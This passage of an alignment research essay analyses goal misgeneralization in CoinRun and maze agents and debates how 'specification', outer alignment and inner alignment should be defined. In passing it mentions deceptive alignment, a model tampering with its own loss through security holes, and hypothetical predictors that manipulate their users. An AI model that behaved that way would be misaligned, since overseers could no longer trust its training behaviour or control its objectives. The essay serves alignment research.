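so it gains value according to how much it resembles the goal, with $S$ setting the measure of resemblance. If we set $\tau$ to 1, give the goal two features and let $S$ scale them by 1 and 3, the formula gives exactly the 0.1 and 0.9 of the example above. The saliency matrix plays the same role as the choice of units.

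This model uses the same 57 fitted constants for all 298 agents, whose networks each have 4.8 million weights. When the experimenters fitted it only to agents trained on a single goal, it successfully predicted the preferences of agents trained on two goals in sequence. Those agents stayed somewhat attracted to the features of their first goal. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued the second goal's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. The third row of the table shows a possible reason, which is that an error of 0.2 changes the right-end weight much less than an error of 1 does.

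The results suggest that biases can be regular enough for a developer to measure them on some agents and then make useful predictions about others. But I don't think they show how to work out an agent's bias from its design, because the experimenters obtained $S$ by fitting it to the behaviour of agents they had already trained. They also used one kind of network and one training algorithm, with a single random seed per agent.

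### Biases that fit into an objective

Some biases have an exact counterpart in the objective. The most familiar is weight decay, in which the designer adds a penalty on large weights to the training loss. In the two-feature model, the objective becomes

$$(w_{\text{coin}} + 3\,w_{\text{end}} - 1)^2 + \lambda\,(w_{\text{coin}}^2 + w_{\text{end}}^2)$$

In Bayesian terms, the squared penalty corresponds to a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, so minimizing the whole expression finds the most probable weights. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the best weights are about (0.099, 0.297) and the output is 0.99, so the penalty slightly reduces accuracy. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, the weights approach (0.1, 0.3), the solution gradient descent found without a penalty.

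Gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, called the minimum-norm solution. Here it puts a weight of 0.1 on the coin and 0.3 on the right end, for a sum of 0.10. Using only the right end gives 0.11, and using only the coin gives 1. The right end's sum is lower than the coin's because its input is larger and so needs a smaller weight. The same preference for small weights can come from a penalty the designer wrote into the objective or from a choice of optimizer and starting point that nobody thought of as a preference.

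For deep networks, the best-known attempt to find such a hidden term is by Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*. Gradient descent moves in steps of finite size, so it doesn't stay on the smooth path of steepest descent. Barrett and Dherin used backward error analysis, a technique from numerical mathematics that looks for a different loss whose smooth path runs closer to the steps actually taken. For a loss $E$ and learning rate $h$, they found

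$$\widetilde{E}(\theta) = E(\theta) + \frac{h}{4}\,\lVert \nabla E(\theta) \rVert^2$$

Gradient descent thus behaves roughly as if the designer had added a penalty on steep slopes, with larger steps giving a larger penalty. Where the original loss is at its minimum, the slope is zero and the penalty vanishes, so adding the penalty doesn't change the global minima. When there are many minima, the penalty can change which one training reaches by changing the path.

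Barrett and Dherin's smallest example is a model that predicts $abx$ from an input $x$, using two weights $a$ and $b$. Any pair with the right product fits a single training example, and these pairs form a curve. In their experiments, larger learning rates led to points on the curve with smaller weights. If the current error is $r$ and the learning rate is $h$, one step of gradient descent multiplies $a^2 - b^2$ by $1 - h^2 r^2 x^2$. Infinitely small steps would leave this difference unchanged, while moderately larger ones shrink it. For a fixed product, the weights are smallest when they are equal in size.

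They also made the hidden penalty explicit by adding $\mu \lVert \nabla E \rVert^2$ to the loss and choosing $\mu$ directly. This improved an image classifier's test accuracy, which is decent evidence that the penalty has a real effect and isn't just a convenient description. A designer can therefore get a similar preference by changing either the learning rate or the objective.

The original derivation applies to training with a moderate learning rate and the full dataset at every step. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) extended the analysis to training on small batches, and *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) extended it to Adam and the related optimizer RMSProp. *Implicit Regularization of Mini-Batch Training in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) applied the modified losses to networks that learn from graphs. It argues that the construction needs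 only gradient descent and a loss that is a sum over the training examples.

This doesn't make an agent's goal easy to predict. The modified loss describes slopes in the space of weights, and we can't tell from it alone whether gentle slopes go with collecting coins or with running to the right. In the two-feature model, the extra term doesn't change the result, because its gradient points in the same direction as the original gradient, so the weights still end at (0.1, 0.3).

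### Outcomes that depend on the random seed

Other biases are much harder to express as a term, because the same procedure gives different results on each run. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues studied production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They varied arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the initial weights, among other things. In every application they studied, the resulting models did equally well on ordinary test data but differed on stress tests of how they generalized.

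A term that describes the outcome of training is informative only if the designer could have written it down beforehand. Without that condition, one could argue that some term always describes the outcome. In the two-feature model, gradient descent ends at the perfect solution closest to the starting weights, so the term could be distance from those weights. For a deep network, someone could define a penalty on distance from the final weights, but this requires running the training first, so the penalty can't help anyone predict or choose the outcome. For most effects of the seed in deep networks, nobody knows how to write down a term beforehand.

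*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds variation between seeds to a method for estimating how often claims of improved performance in medical imaging are false. With this variation included, researchers need more evidence before claiming that one model is better than another.

Variation between seeds is good evidence that the data left something undetermined, but a lack of variation doesn't show that the data determined everything. The CoinRun result was the same across ten seeds, although the training levels were consistent with more than one goal. The bias there seems to come from parts of the training process that all ten runs shared.

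### Colour against shape

In a second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. Because position played no role, this is a cleaner test of which visual features a network learns to pursue. The researchers then gave the agent mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so it had to choose between the right colour and the right shape. They left out trials in which the agent had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. The agent went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, so if the designer wanted it to seek lines, it had learned the wrong goal.

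In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents to test whether colour is easier for such a network to learn than shape. They first noticed that the original game shrinks each image before the agent sees it, which made line-shaped objects disappear about half the time and gems only about 20 percent of the time. The agents may therefore have gone for the gem partly because it was visible more often.

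Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze without this problem and still found that most agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line. Neither a preference for yellow things nor a preference for lines would explain both results. The explanation seems to be that computer images store separate values for red, green and blue, and pure yellow is full red and full green with no blue. During training, an agent can therefore find the yellow line by looking only at the red values or only at the green ones, and training doesn't favour either. An agent that relies on the green values will then go for a green line, which makes it look as if it has switched from preferring a colour to preferring a shape.

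This is the two-feature model again, with red and green in place of the coin and the right end. Against a black background, roughly half the agents trained on yellow lines chose a red line and the rest chose a green one. The agents differed only in their random seed, which set both the initial weights and the training levels. The channel explanation is incomplete, since an agent's choice between red and green lines explained only about 56 percent of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line.

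Among 512 agents that learned to reach a white line and differed only in their random seed, just one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A developer who trained even a hundred agents would probably not have seen this behaviour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that similar outliers might exist among much larger models, where training hundreds of copies to look for them would be infeasible.

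In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, by contrast, shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. That paper attributes the preference to known biases of convolutional networks, the standard kind for images, but Langosco and colleagues also used a convolutional network and got the opposite result. The games differ in their colours, objects and image sizes, and any of these could matter. The rule that convolutional networks prefer shape is clearly too simple for a developer to predict what a particular agent will pursue.

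### Two proxies from one training run

The CoinRun agent learned two different proxies in the same training run. Its training algorithm uses an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The algorithm uses the critic's estimates to determine which of the actor's choices to reinforce.

Langosco and colleagues measured what the critic valued by showing it 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had apparently learned to value the wall at the end. They then made that wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an actor that shared its proxy should have stopped there or come back. Instead, the actor passed through the wall and kept moving right in all 114 trials in which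 it reached the wall.

Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and the critic have different inductive biases. This is plausible, but the two also have different jobs, and that could account for a lot of the difference. In training, an actor could do well by moving right and dodging obstacles. It didn't need to recognize the end of a level, because the level ended when it got there. The critic had to estimate how close the reward was, and a wall that always stood next to the coin was a reliable clue. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but it shows that one set of rewards on one set of levels can produce two different proxies. As Langosco and colleagues point out, an actor might therefore pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned to value the right thing.

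### Is the bias only a tie-breaker?

All the examples so far suggest that the rewards narrow the candidates down to the goals that fit, and the bias determines which of those is learned. The maze with cheese near the upper right corner has become the main example used to argue against this view.

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks on this maze, each with the cheese placed somewhere in a region at the top right corner. The region was a single square for the first network, 2 by 2 for the second, and so on up to 15 by 15. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the 5-by-5 network in detail. In about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was outside that region and the agent at some point had to choose between the path to the cheese and the path to the corner, the network reached the cheese 71.4 percent of the time. In many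 of the other mazes it headed for the corner, and in some it went to neither.

Mini and colleagues could predict with 82.4 percent accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, using three distances in the maze. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close to it or close to the corner. The researchers also found eleven channels in the network that track where the cheese is, and could often redirect the agent by changing a single value in one of them. So the network had learned to represent the cheese's location, but how strongly the agent pursued the cheese depended on the circumstances.

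Some alignment researchers have argued in informal online discussion that the tie-breaker picture doesn't fit this network. If the cheese can be anywhere in a 5-by-5 region, an agent that just goes to the corner will often miss it, so "go to the corner" doesn't maximize reward in training. If the bias only chose between goals that do, training should have produced an agent that always goes to the cheese. Since it didn't, the bias must be able to outweigh reward.

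I find this argument weaker than it looks, because the evidence comes from mazes unlike those in training. Mini and colleagues deliberately left out mazes with cheese in the top right 5-by-5 region, so their 71.4 percent doesn't measure how much reward the network earned where it was trained. An agent that heads for the upper right and then goes to any cheese it finds nearby would get the cheese in practically every training maze but ignore a lot of cheese elsewhere, which is roughly how this network behaves. That policy could earn the same training reward as "always go to the cheese", or very nearly the same, and inductive bias could still be what decides between them. The argument does show that "go to the corner" is a poor description of what the network learned.

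A better argument for the same conclusion came from a participant in the discussion, who doubted that anyone really believes in the tie-breaker picture because it would imply that networks simply memorize their training data. A policy that had memorized the best route through each of the 100,000 training mazes would earn more reward in training than any general policy that made even a few mistakes. If reward strictly came first, training should always favour the memorizer, but networks often learn slightly imperfect general rules.

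The mathematics also gives no reason to expect reward to take strict priority over inductive bias. The Bayesian version adds the log prior to the log likelihood, so a strong enough bias can outweigh a somewhat better fit. If the prior odds on the coin are 1 to 9, three levels that together favour it 8 to 1 still leave the odds slightly against it, at 8 to 9. Weight decay likewise allows a small error in exchange for smaller weights. Implicit gradient regularization is closer to a tie-breaker, because it doesn't move the global minima but affects which one training reaches.

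Another possible explanation for the maze result is that the 5-by-5 network needed more training, although the team rejected this in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the online post that preceded their paper. One useful test would be to run the network on mazes from its training distribution and compare its reward with the best achievable. A clear shortfall that persisted with more training would be good evidence that the bias had overridden the reward. A near-perfect score would be consistent with the bias, in this network, only breaking ties between goals that fit the training data.

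## The argument that a misgeneralized goal is a specification failure

If inductive biases determine which of several goals an agent learns, then whoever chooses the network and the optimizer affects the goal, even unintentionally. This is a reason to doubt the central claim about goal misgeneralization, which Shah and colleagues state in their abstract, that a system may pursue an undesired goal "even when the specification is correct". On the wide reading, the specification includes the inductive biases, and any specification that leads to an undesired goal is incorrect, so this cannot happen.

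### Four premises and a conclusion

The argument for this view goes as follows:

1. A specification is what the designer supplies to determine the result of training.
2. The reward function and the training data leave the goal open, because more than one goal fits them.
3. The inductive biases close the gap by determining which of those goals the system learns.
4. The designer supplied the inductive biases too, by choosing the network, the optimizer and the starting weights.
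5. Therefore the inductive biases are part of the specification, and if the system learns a bad goal, the specification was bad.

CoinRun is a clear case of premise 2. On premise 3, Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralization unavoidable in CoinRun and their mazes if the inductive biases don't match the intended behaviour. "Unavoidable" is probably a little too strong, because the random seed can also affect what an agent learns.

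Premise 4 is true in the sense that the designer could have chosen a different network or optimizer. But most people who train with Adam probably chose it because it works well, without knowing which goals it favours.

Premise 1 links these facts about training to a claim about specifications. The best reason to accept it is that changing the biases can have the same effect as changing the data. In the two-feature model of CoinRun, recording the right-hand end as 1/3 instead of 3 had nearly the same effect as adding a second training example. If the extra example improves the specification, it seems arbitrary to deny that the new encoding improves it too.

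Langosco and colleagues remark in passing that a different inductive bias may be necessary "to specify the intended OOD [out-of-distribution] behavior", which suggests the same conclusion. This is compatible with their view that the reward was correct, as long as a correct reward function can leave the agent's behaviour unspecified, which is roughly premise 2.

### Wentworth's two cases

The alignment researcher John Wentworth used a different argument to reach a similar-sounding conclusion in *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020). He claimed that if the optimizer does its job, a failure to generalize from training to deployment is always an outer alignment failure.

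Wentworth's main example is human evolution, with evolution as the optimizer and reproductive fitness as the objective. Wanting birth control did not reduce fitness in the ancestral environment, because none was available, but it does in the modern one. He calls this an outer alignment failure, since fitness in the ancestral environment turned out to be a poor proxy for fitness today. He counts masturbation as a true inner alignment failure, because it was always available and presumably wasted a little effort, so a more thorough optimizer would have got rid of it.

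The argument applies even if the evolved creature has no goals. A virus that spreads quickly among the rodents of one island may spread poorly on the mainland, and Wentworth attributes this to the same kind of mismatch between environments.

For reinforcement learning, he defines the optimal policy as the one that gets the most reward on the training distribution. In symbols,

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\left[\sum_t r_t \,\middle|\, \pi\right]$$

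where $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$. Suppose training produces a policy that behaves badly in deployment. If that policy is optimal, then the training objective gives its highest score to something the designer doesn't want, so outer alignment has failed. If it is not optimal, a higher-scoring policy existed and the optimizer failed to find it. There is no third case, so once outer alignment holds, only imperfect optimization can produce a misaligned policy.

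The proof is valid, but it depends heavily on Wentworth's definition of outer alignment. He requires that every system that performs well in training also perform well in deployment, so a single exception counts as an outer alignment failure. The definition also covers deceptive alignment, in which a system recognizes that it is in training and behaves well until deployment. If such a system can earn the highest possible training reward, Wentworth attributes the failure to the objective.

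He limits inner alignment to cases where part of a system exploits a weakness in the optimizer. His example is greedy genes, which bias inheritance in their own favour and can persist even though they somewhat reduce the organism's fitness. On this view, inner alignment is conceptually easy because it only requires optimizing the objective fully, but it may still be very difficult in practice.

The two cases are not straightforward to apply to real agents, because almost none are exactly optimal. A CoinRun agent that dies on one training level in a hundred is suboptimal, but that isn't why it runs past coins. Wentworth's evolutionary examples suggest a more useful test, which is whether further optimization would have removed the unwanted behaviour. In CoinRun it would not have, because every training coin was at the right-hand end, so CoinRun belongs in the first case. The maze network that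 trained with cheese in a 5-by-5 region is harder to classify, because the answer depends on whether it fell short of the best achievable reward on its training mazes.

### The goal an agent learns and the goals it could have learned

Wentworth's argument is easy to confuse with the argument from inductive biases, but the two apply different tests. Let $\Pi^*$ be the set of policies that get the highest reward in training, $G$ the set of policies that behave well in deployment, and $\hat\pi$ the policy that training actually produces. Wentworth requires

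$$\Pi^* \subseteq G$$

while the wide reading only requires

$$\hat\pi \in G$$

Suppose a second team trains an agent on the original CoinRun levels with the original reward, but uses a network that strongly favours small, distinct objects as targets. Its agent collects coins wherever they are. On the wide reading, only the first team's specification was faulty. By Wentworth's definition, both teams had the same faulty objective, because running to the end would have earned the second agent just as much reward in training. CoinRun therefore counts as an outer alignment failure whichever goal the agent learns, and one could establish this before training.

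The tests can also differ in the other direction. If every optimal policy would behave well but the optimizer gets stuck on a poor policy, the second condition fails and the first still holds. Wentworth would blame the optimization, while someone who accepts the wide reading would have to blame the specification, at least if the specification includes the optimizer.

Wentworth's proof can't replace premises 3 and 4, because it doesn't refer to inductive biases or depend on who chose them. It is an argument that the reward and the training levels were jointly at fault.

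His standard is also extremely hard to meet, because almost any training set allows a policy that plays perfectly on every training level and jumps into a saw on all the others. A commenter on Wentworth's post gave a simpler example, in which someone adds a 0 to each training input and a 1 to each deployment input. By Wentworth's definition, this alone creates an outer alignment failure, because the objective has changed from "be aligned" to "be aligned during training". The wide reading is easier to meet, because such policies matter only if the training process produces one.

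### Hubinger's definition, which looks only at the objective

Evan Hubinger, who helped introduce the distinction between outer and inner alignment, rejects both ways of widening the term "outer alignment". In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), he defines it as a property of an objective function, which is outer aligned if all models that perform optimally on it "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data" are intent aligned. Roughly, a model is intent aligned if it would do nothing that humans would judge to be bad if it pursued its apparent goal without making mistakes.

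Hubinger's "infinite data" condition requires optimal performance on every input the model ever encounters, including those in deployment, not just on an endless supply of levels with the coin at the right-hand end. An agent that runs past a coin on a test level gets no reward when it could have got 10, so it isn't optimal in this sense. CoinRun's objective therefore meets the definition. Inductive biases play no part in the definition, because the infinite-data limit leaves no unseen situations in which they could affect the model's behavior.

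Hubinger's definition also separates two reward functions that Wentworth's original definition does not. The coin reward and the cell reward, which pays for reaching the coin's usual square, give the same rewards in training, so they have the same optimal policies in Wentworth's sense, and both fail. Under Hubinger's definition, only the cell reward fails. This preserves the intuition that only one of the two programs contains a mistake, but it means judging them by rewards that had no influence on training.

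Hubinger does not call CoinRun an inner alignment failure either, at least not on the evidence available. He reserves that term for failures in mesa-optimizers, which are learned systems that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective. He calls the more general problem, in which a system behaves as if it had the wrong objective, a failure of objective robustness. He separates this from capability robustness, the ability to effectively pursue, outside training, whatever objective the behaviour reveals. Getting stuck would be a failure of capability robustness, while running past the coin would be a failure of objective robustness.

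A comment under Wentworth's post illustrates a difficulty with the definition, using a system that predicts cancer from MRI scans. The scans don't settle every case, so similar scans can come from patients with and without cancer. Suppose 60 percent of the training patients with a certain kind of scan have cancer, but only 30 percent of later patients with that kind of scan do. The best single guess changes from "cancer" to "no cancer", even though the system saw plenty of these scans in training. Covering every possible input is therefore not enough, because the frequencies matter too. Hubinger's answer for reinforcement learning is to ask for the policy that is optimal in the environment the system actually encounters. Wentworth accepted a definition of this kind as valid, but asked why it was useful.

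In the thread *Is “outer alignment” meant to be applicable in the general case?*, Hubinger divides the designer's choices more explicitly. He assigns the objective, loss function and environment to outer alignment, and the inductive biases, architecture and optimization procedure to inner alignment. Including the environment is surprising, since his other definition mentions only the objective function. If "environment" includes the choice of training levels, then a game with every coin in the same place looks like an outer alignment problem after all. But Hubinger may mean only the environment in which the reward function is defined, which would remove the tension.

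A remark in the same thread makes it harder to limit specifications to what a designer writes down on purpose. Asked about a model that exploits a security hole in the hardware or software to tamper with its own loss, Hubinger said he would call this an outer alignment failure, because he considers the ways in which a loss function can be hacked "part of the specification" of that function. He is evidently willing to count unintended features of the set-up, such as security holes, as specification, but only where they affect the system's score. Inductive biases don't change the score of any policy, only the chance that training will find it.

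Hubinger still considers the biases important. In another online discussion, he objected to the suggestion that problems arise only from flawed feedback, since a bad prior can produce a highly misaligned model even when the feedback is perfect. His example was the universal prior, used by a theoretical predictor that considers every computer program and gives shorter ones more weight. Some researchers argue that certain short programs would contain intelligent agents, which might predict accurately for a while in order to manipulate whoever relied on the predictions. *prediction can be outer aligned at optimum* likewise classifies this as an inner alignment problem.

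Hubinger can therefore accept premises 2, 3 and 4 and still reject the conclusion. He says that a whole training process can be aligned or misaligned, and uses "outer aligned" only for one component of it. Someone who thinks CoinRun's designers made a poor set of choices can say so in these terms without claiming that they misstated the goal.

### Ngo's objection and Wentworth's restatement

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, raised the most important objection in the comments on Wentworth's post. Training environments never match deployment exactly, and developers can't simulate every dangerous behaviour in advance. Ngo argued that if any failure after a distribution shift counts as an outer alignment failure, then in practice every problem does. He added that even if a bad behaviour appeared in training and survived, one could blame the data for not including enough examples of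 it. He thought the most plausible threats from AI involve systems gaining access to capabilities they didn't have in training, so the definition would class nearly all the cases people worry about as outer alignment failures.

Wentworth replied that he wasn't asking for identical environments, only for an architecture robust to the kinds of shift that matter. He thought this was achievable and cited causal structure learning, which tries to learn what causes what rather than just what goes together. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that outer alignment would be impossible, but it doesn't quite fit his definition. An architecture can help satisfy "all optimal policies behave well" by making the bad policies impossible to represent, as when the two-feature model has no input for the right-hand end. If the architecture only makes bad policies less likely, they still belong to $\Pi^*$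 and the objective still fails. A mere preference for good policies could help only under the wide reading's test, which is applied to the policy training actually finds.

Ngo also proposed a different way to classify failures. Bad behaviour would be an outer problem if the training reward function, or a natural generalization of it, would have rewarded the behaviour highly. It would be an inner problem if the agent was a mesa-optimizer that deliberately chose the behaviour to further its goals. Anything else would be a robustness problem. Wentworth tried to redo his proof with Ngo's definition, arguing that either the reward function rewarded the behaviour highly, in which case outer alignment failed, or it didn't, in which case the training process failed to optimize.

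This second version of the proof doesn't work for CoinRun. The coin reward gives nothing for running past a coin on a test level, so the first option is false. But the optimizer didn't fail either, because it missed no reward on the training levels. The original proof didn't have this problem because it used only the training distribution. Once the reward function also applies to deployment, a policy can be optimal in training but not in deployment.

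As the discussion went on, the two sides realized that they were using "outer alignment" for different things. Ngo took it to mean choosing an objective function, and suspected that Wentworth meant choosing an objective function and an environment. Wentworth then agreed that one could split his condition in two, and added an update to the post with the following restatement:

$$\text{outer alignment} + \text{no generalization error} + \text{full optimization} \Rightarrow \text{alignment}$$

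Outer alignment now means that the reward function would score good policies highly if applied in deployment. The absence of generalization error means that policies that perform well in training also do so in deployment. CoinRun meets the first condition but not the second, so it no longer counts as an outer alignment failure. Wentworth wrote that these definitions seemed to divide things up reasonably, though he found the names misleading.

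The change doesn't affect his main point, which is that mesa-optimizers are a problem in their own right only when they exploit an imperfect optimizer, since generalization errors can occur with or without them. But anyone who cites him for the view that goal misgeneralization is always a specification failure has to rely on the earlier wording or argue separately that the second condition is part of the specification. The strict test also remains, now as part of the second condition. If "policies which perform well in training" means all such policies, CoinRun's levels still fail that condition even when the agent happens to learn to get the coin.

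Ngo later set out another approach that avoids asking what reward a policy would get in deployment. *Outer vs inner misalignment* distinguishes failures caused primarily by incorrect training rewards from those caused primarily by inductive biases. This fits the contrast between CoastRunners and CoinRun quite well. It is less clear how the choice of training levels fits into this distinction. CoinRun's rewards were correct on every training level, but a different set of levels would have given a different result with the same biases.

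*On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* treats the disagreement as one about responsibilities, and recommends deciding explicitly which belong to the reward function and which to the training process. Its example is an AI system that must not kidnap people. If the system is narrow, it seems unreasonable to expect the designer to rule out kidnapping in the reward or provide training data against it, because the system should just learn its limited task. If the system is very general, kidnapping is among the things it might do. The same omission could then be a specification gap for one system and not for the other, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that counts everything the designer supplied as part of the specification.

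### If everything is specified, nothing can depart from the specification

Ngo objected to Wentworth's definition, but his objection applies more strongly to the argument from inductive biases. Wentworth still treated imperfect optimization as a separate kind of failure. On the wide reading, the specification includes the optimizer, so there is no obvious way to separate imperfect optimization from specification failure.

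Suppose we write the whole training process as a function,

$$\hat\pi = T(r, D, b, s)$$

where $r$ is the reward function, $D$ the training data, $b$ everything that contributes to the inductive biases and $s$ the random seed. Apart from small differences in rounding, the same four inputs always produce the same policy. If all four are part of the specification, then the system always does exactly what the designer specified. The gap between blueprint and behaviour, which is where Shah and colleagues located goal misgeneralization, closes completely.

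It also follows that every unwanted result shows a bad specification. Suppose the designer stops training a CoinRun agent after 1 million time steps instead of 200 million, and the agent gets stuck in front of the first obstacle. The designer chose the length of training, and that affects which policy comes out, so the stuck agent is a specification failure in the same sense as the CoastRunners boat and the agent that runs past the coin. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a scenario in which a developer specifies a goal imperfectly and the system then also generalizes badly, which this version of the wide reading would count as one problem.

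A specification is normally a standard that a product can fail to meet. A bridge can collapse because the drawings called for a beam that was too thin, or because the builder used weaker steel than the drawings required. If the specification included every fact about the steel that went into the bridge, the builder could never depart from it. Similarly, if inductive biases count as specified, no trained system could violate its specification. *prediction can be outer aligned at optimum* makes a comparable complaint about one definition of outer alignment, which it calls bad because almost nothing would satisfy it.

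A defender of the argument could reply that a trivial claim can still be true. Some different set of choices would have produced a CoinRun agent that gets the coin, and another would have produced one that doesn't get stuck. The defender can also recover the old distinctions by dividing specification failures into reward failures, data failures and bias failures. This is consistent, but the debate about whether CoinRun resembles CoastRunners then becomes a debate about whether they are the same kind of specification failure, and both sides still rely on the same facts.

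Another reply is to exclude the seed from the specification, since designers rarely pick a seed for its effect on the agent's goal. This avoids the claim that every system does exactly what its designer specified, because the same specification can now produce different policies. It doesn't help with the stuck agent if the agent gets stuck on every seed. It also weakens premise 3, because the biases no longer determine the outcome by themselves. If the one outlier among Ramanauskas and Şimşek's 512 agents learned the wrong goal, that alone wouldn't show that the specification was bad, since the same specification produced the other 511. The defender could say that a specification is bad to the extent that it allows such outcomes, but would then have to decide how often is too often. CoinRun is easier for the defender, because all ten seeds led to the same failure.

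The triviality objection counts against premise 1. Premises 2 and 3 describe what happens in training, and drawing an absurd conclusion from them doesn't make them less plausible. In premise 1, "what the designer supplies to determine the result" can mean everything the designer supplies that affects the result, including the length of training and the seed, or it can mean what the designer supplies *in order to* determine the result. The second reading is closer to the ordinary use of "specification".

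The second meaning avoids the triviality, but it makes premise 4 false for most training runs. Somebody who picks Adam because it trains quickly has supplied an inductive bias, but not in order to determine the agent's goal. The argument looks sound partly because premise 1 is plausible under the second meaning and premise 4 is true under the first.

Both premises can hold in the same sense if the designer chooses a bias because of the goal it favours. Suppose someone records the right-hand end of the level as 1/3 because they expect this to make the agent rely on the coin. If it has the opposite effect and the agent runs to the end, they have misspecified what they wanted, even though every reward was correct.

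## When a design choice counts as part of the specification

Few designers rescale an input to make an agent rely on the coin. Whether more ordinary choices, such as a learning rate or a convolutional network, belong to the specification depends on what "specification" means. It can mean the standard people use to judge whether a product is correct, or everything that caused the product to turn out as it did. CoinRun's reward function is both, because it shaped the agent and the experimenters also used it to score the agent on new levels. A learning rate is a cause, but it probably couldn't be a standard for a goal.

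### Standards and causes

Raymond Turner, a philosopher of computer science, wrote in 2011 that "something is a specification when it is given correctness jurisdiction over an artefact". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Philosophy of Computer Science* gives this definition a central place. Roughly, if people treat a description as a system's specification and the system doesn't match it, they conclude that the system is at fault.

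Turner (2020), in *Computational Intention*, illustrates this with the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two given numbers. The definition is just mathematics until someone decides that a program has to agree with it, which makes it a specification. If someone instead finds the same program on a scrap of paper, runs it a few times and guesses that it computes greatest common divisors, the definition is a theory of the program. When the program and the definition disagree, people change the program if the definition is a specification, and change the definition if it is a theory.

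CoinRun's reward function passes this test. When the agent ran past the coin, Langosco and colleagues counted that as the agent's failure and kept the reward. Nobody proposed changing the goal to "go to the end" to fit the agent. With OpenAI's boat, however, the designers decided that the score should change. Turner allows for this, because his account is an idealization and people do revise a specification that turns out not to express what they wanted. The boat's designers judged the score against what they wanted, and it fell short.

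A learning rate fails the test because it is consistent with any goal. A learning rate of 0.0005, for example, is consistent with an agent that collects coins and with one that runs past them.

The learning rate can still be a standard for something other than the goal. The encyclopedia entry describes computing systems as a series of levels, from the intention through the specification, algorithm and code down to the running machine, where each level sets the standard for the one below. If the designer's settings file gives a learning rate of 0.0005 and a typing error makes the training program use 0.005, the program is wrong. So the learning rate is part of the specification of the training run, but not of the goal. The wide reading probably seems plausible partly because it treats these two specifications as one.

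A convolution is a harder case. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so moving a coin across the image moves the layer's response without otherwise changing it, except near the edges. A designer might want the whole agent to treat a coin the same way wherever it appears on the screen. That is a standard the agent can violate, because later layers can still treat positions differently. The convolution is only a means of getting closer to that standard.

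Treating a specification as a set of causes raises a problem familiar from philosophical theories of function. According to causal-role theories, a device's function depends on what it can actually do. The philosopher Peter Kroes objects, as reported in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, that a device that can't perform its intended function would then not have that function, so it could never malfunction. The triviality objection to the wide reading is a version of the same complaint.

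If the standard is instead what the designer had in mind, it can still fit more than one goal. The philosopher Saul Kripke imagined someone who has only ever added small numbers. Everything this person has done fits addition, but it also fits "quus", an operation that agrees with addition on small numbers and gives 5 for larger ones. Similarly, if a designer has only ever pictured coins at the right-hand end of a level, that picture fits both "get the coin" and "go to the end". The earlier entry's solution, which draws on the philosopher David Pears, is that people show what they take as a specification by how they check the result. Langosco and colleagues checked their agent on levels with the coin elsewhere and scored it by whether it got the coin.

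### A bad design for a good specification

*On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) offers some support for the wide reading. It argues that software cannot malfunction in the way a screwdriver can. A worn screwdriver works less well than others of its type, but all copies of a program share one design, so if one copy misbehaves the others will too, and the error must be in the design. In the paper's example, a programmer who means to multiply two numbers writes x + y instead of x * y, and the program reliably adds them.

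Similarly, every copy of the trained CoinRun agent has the same weights and runs past the coin just as reliably, so we naturally look for the error in how people made it.

But Floridi and colleagues separate the specification from the design, so they don't conclude that the specification must have been wrong. They call a design correct if it allows every copy to do what the specification calls for. In one of their examples, a program's specification is to obtain the factorial of an integer. The algorithm and the code come later, and a programmer could get either wrong while the specification remained correct. CoinRun divides up in the same way, with "get the coin" as a correct specification and the levels, network and optimizer as a poor design for meeting it. "Design error" therefore covers everything that would be at fault on the wide reading, without implying that anyone misstated the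 goal.

Even the term "design error" may assign too much responsibility to the designer. In *Can't Software Malfunction?*, de Haas and Houkes (2025) reject the claim that every software failure without a hardware fault is a design error. They argue that this claim assumes engineers have complete control over a machine through a self-contained piece of software. But software has become too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably, and many other people and systems are involved in making and running it. In a short summary of the same title, de Haas adds that there is often no single answer to who could have anticipated a failure.

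Their argument is about ordinary software, whose programmers at least write the instructions. The designer of a CoinRun agent writes none of its weights, so complete control is even less plausible. This weakens the inference that a designer who supplied the optimizer also specified what it did to the goal.

### The statistician's usage

Statisticians use "specification" more broadly, which is probably the best precedent for the wide reading. They specify a model by stating the family of processes that might have produced the data, such as a straight line plus random noise. The model is misspecified if the real process isn't in that family. If the real relationship is a curve, for example, more data only gives a more precise estimate of the best straight line. Bayesian statisticians also include a prior in the model, and many would call a prior misspecified if it strongly favours the wrong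 values. A neural network architecture is a model class and its inductive biases act roughly like a prior, so on this usage a bias towards running right looks like a misspecification.

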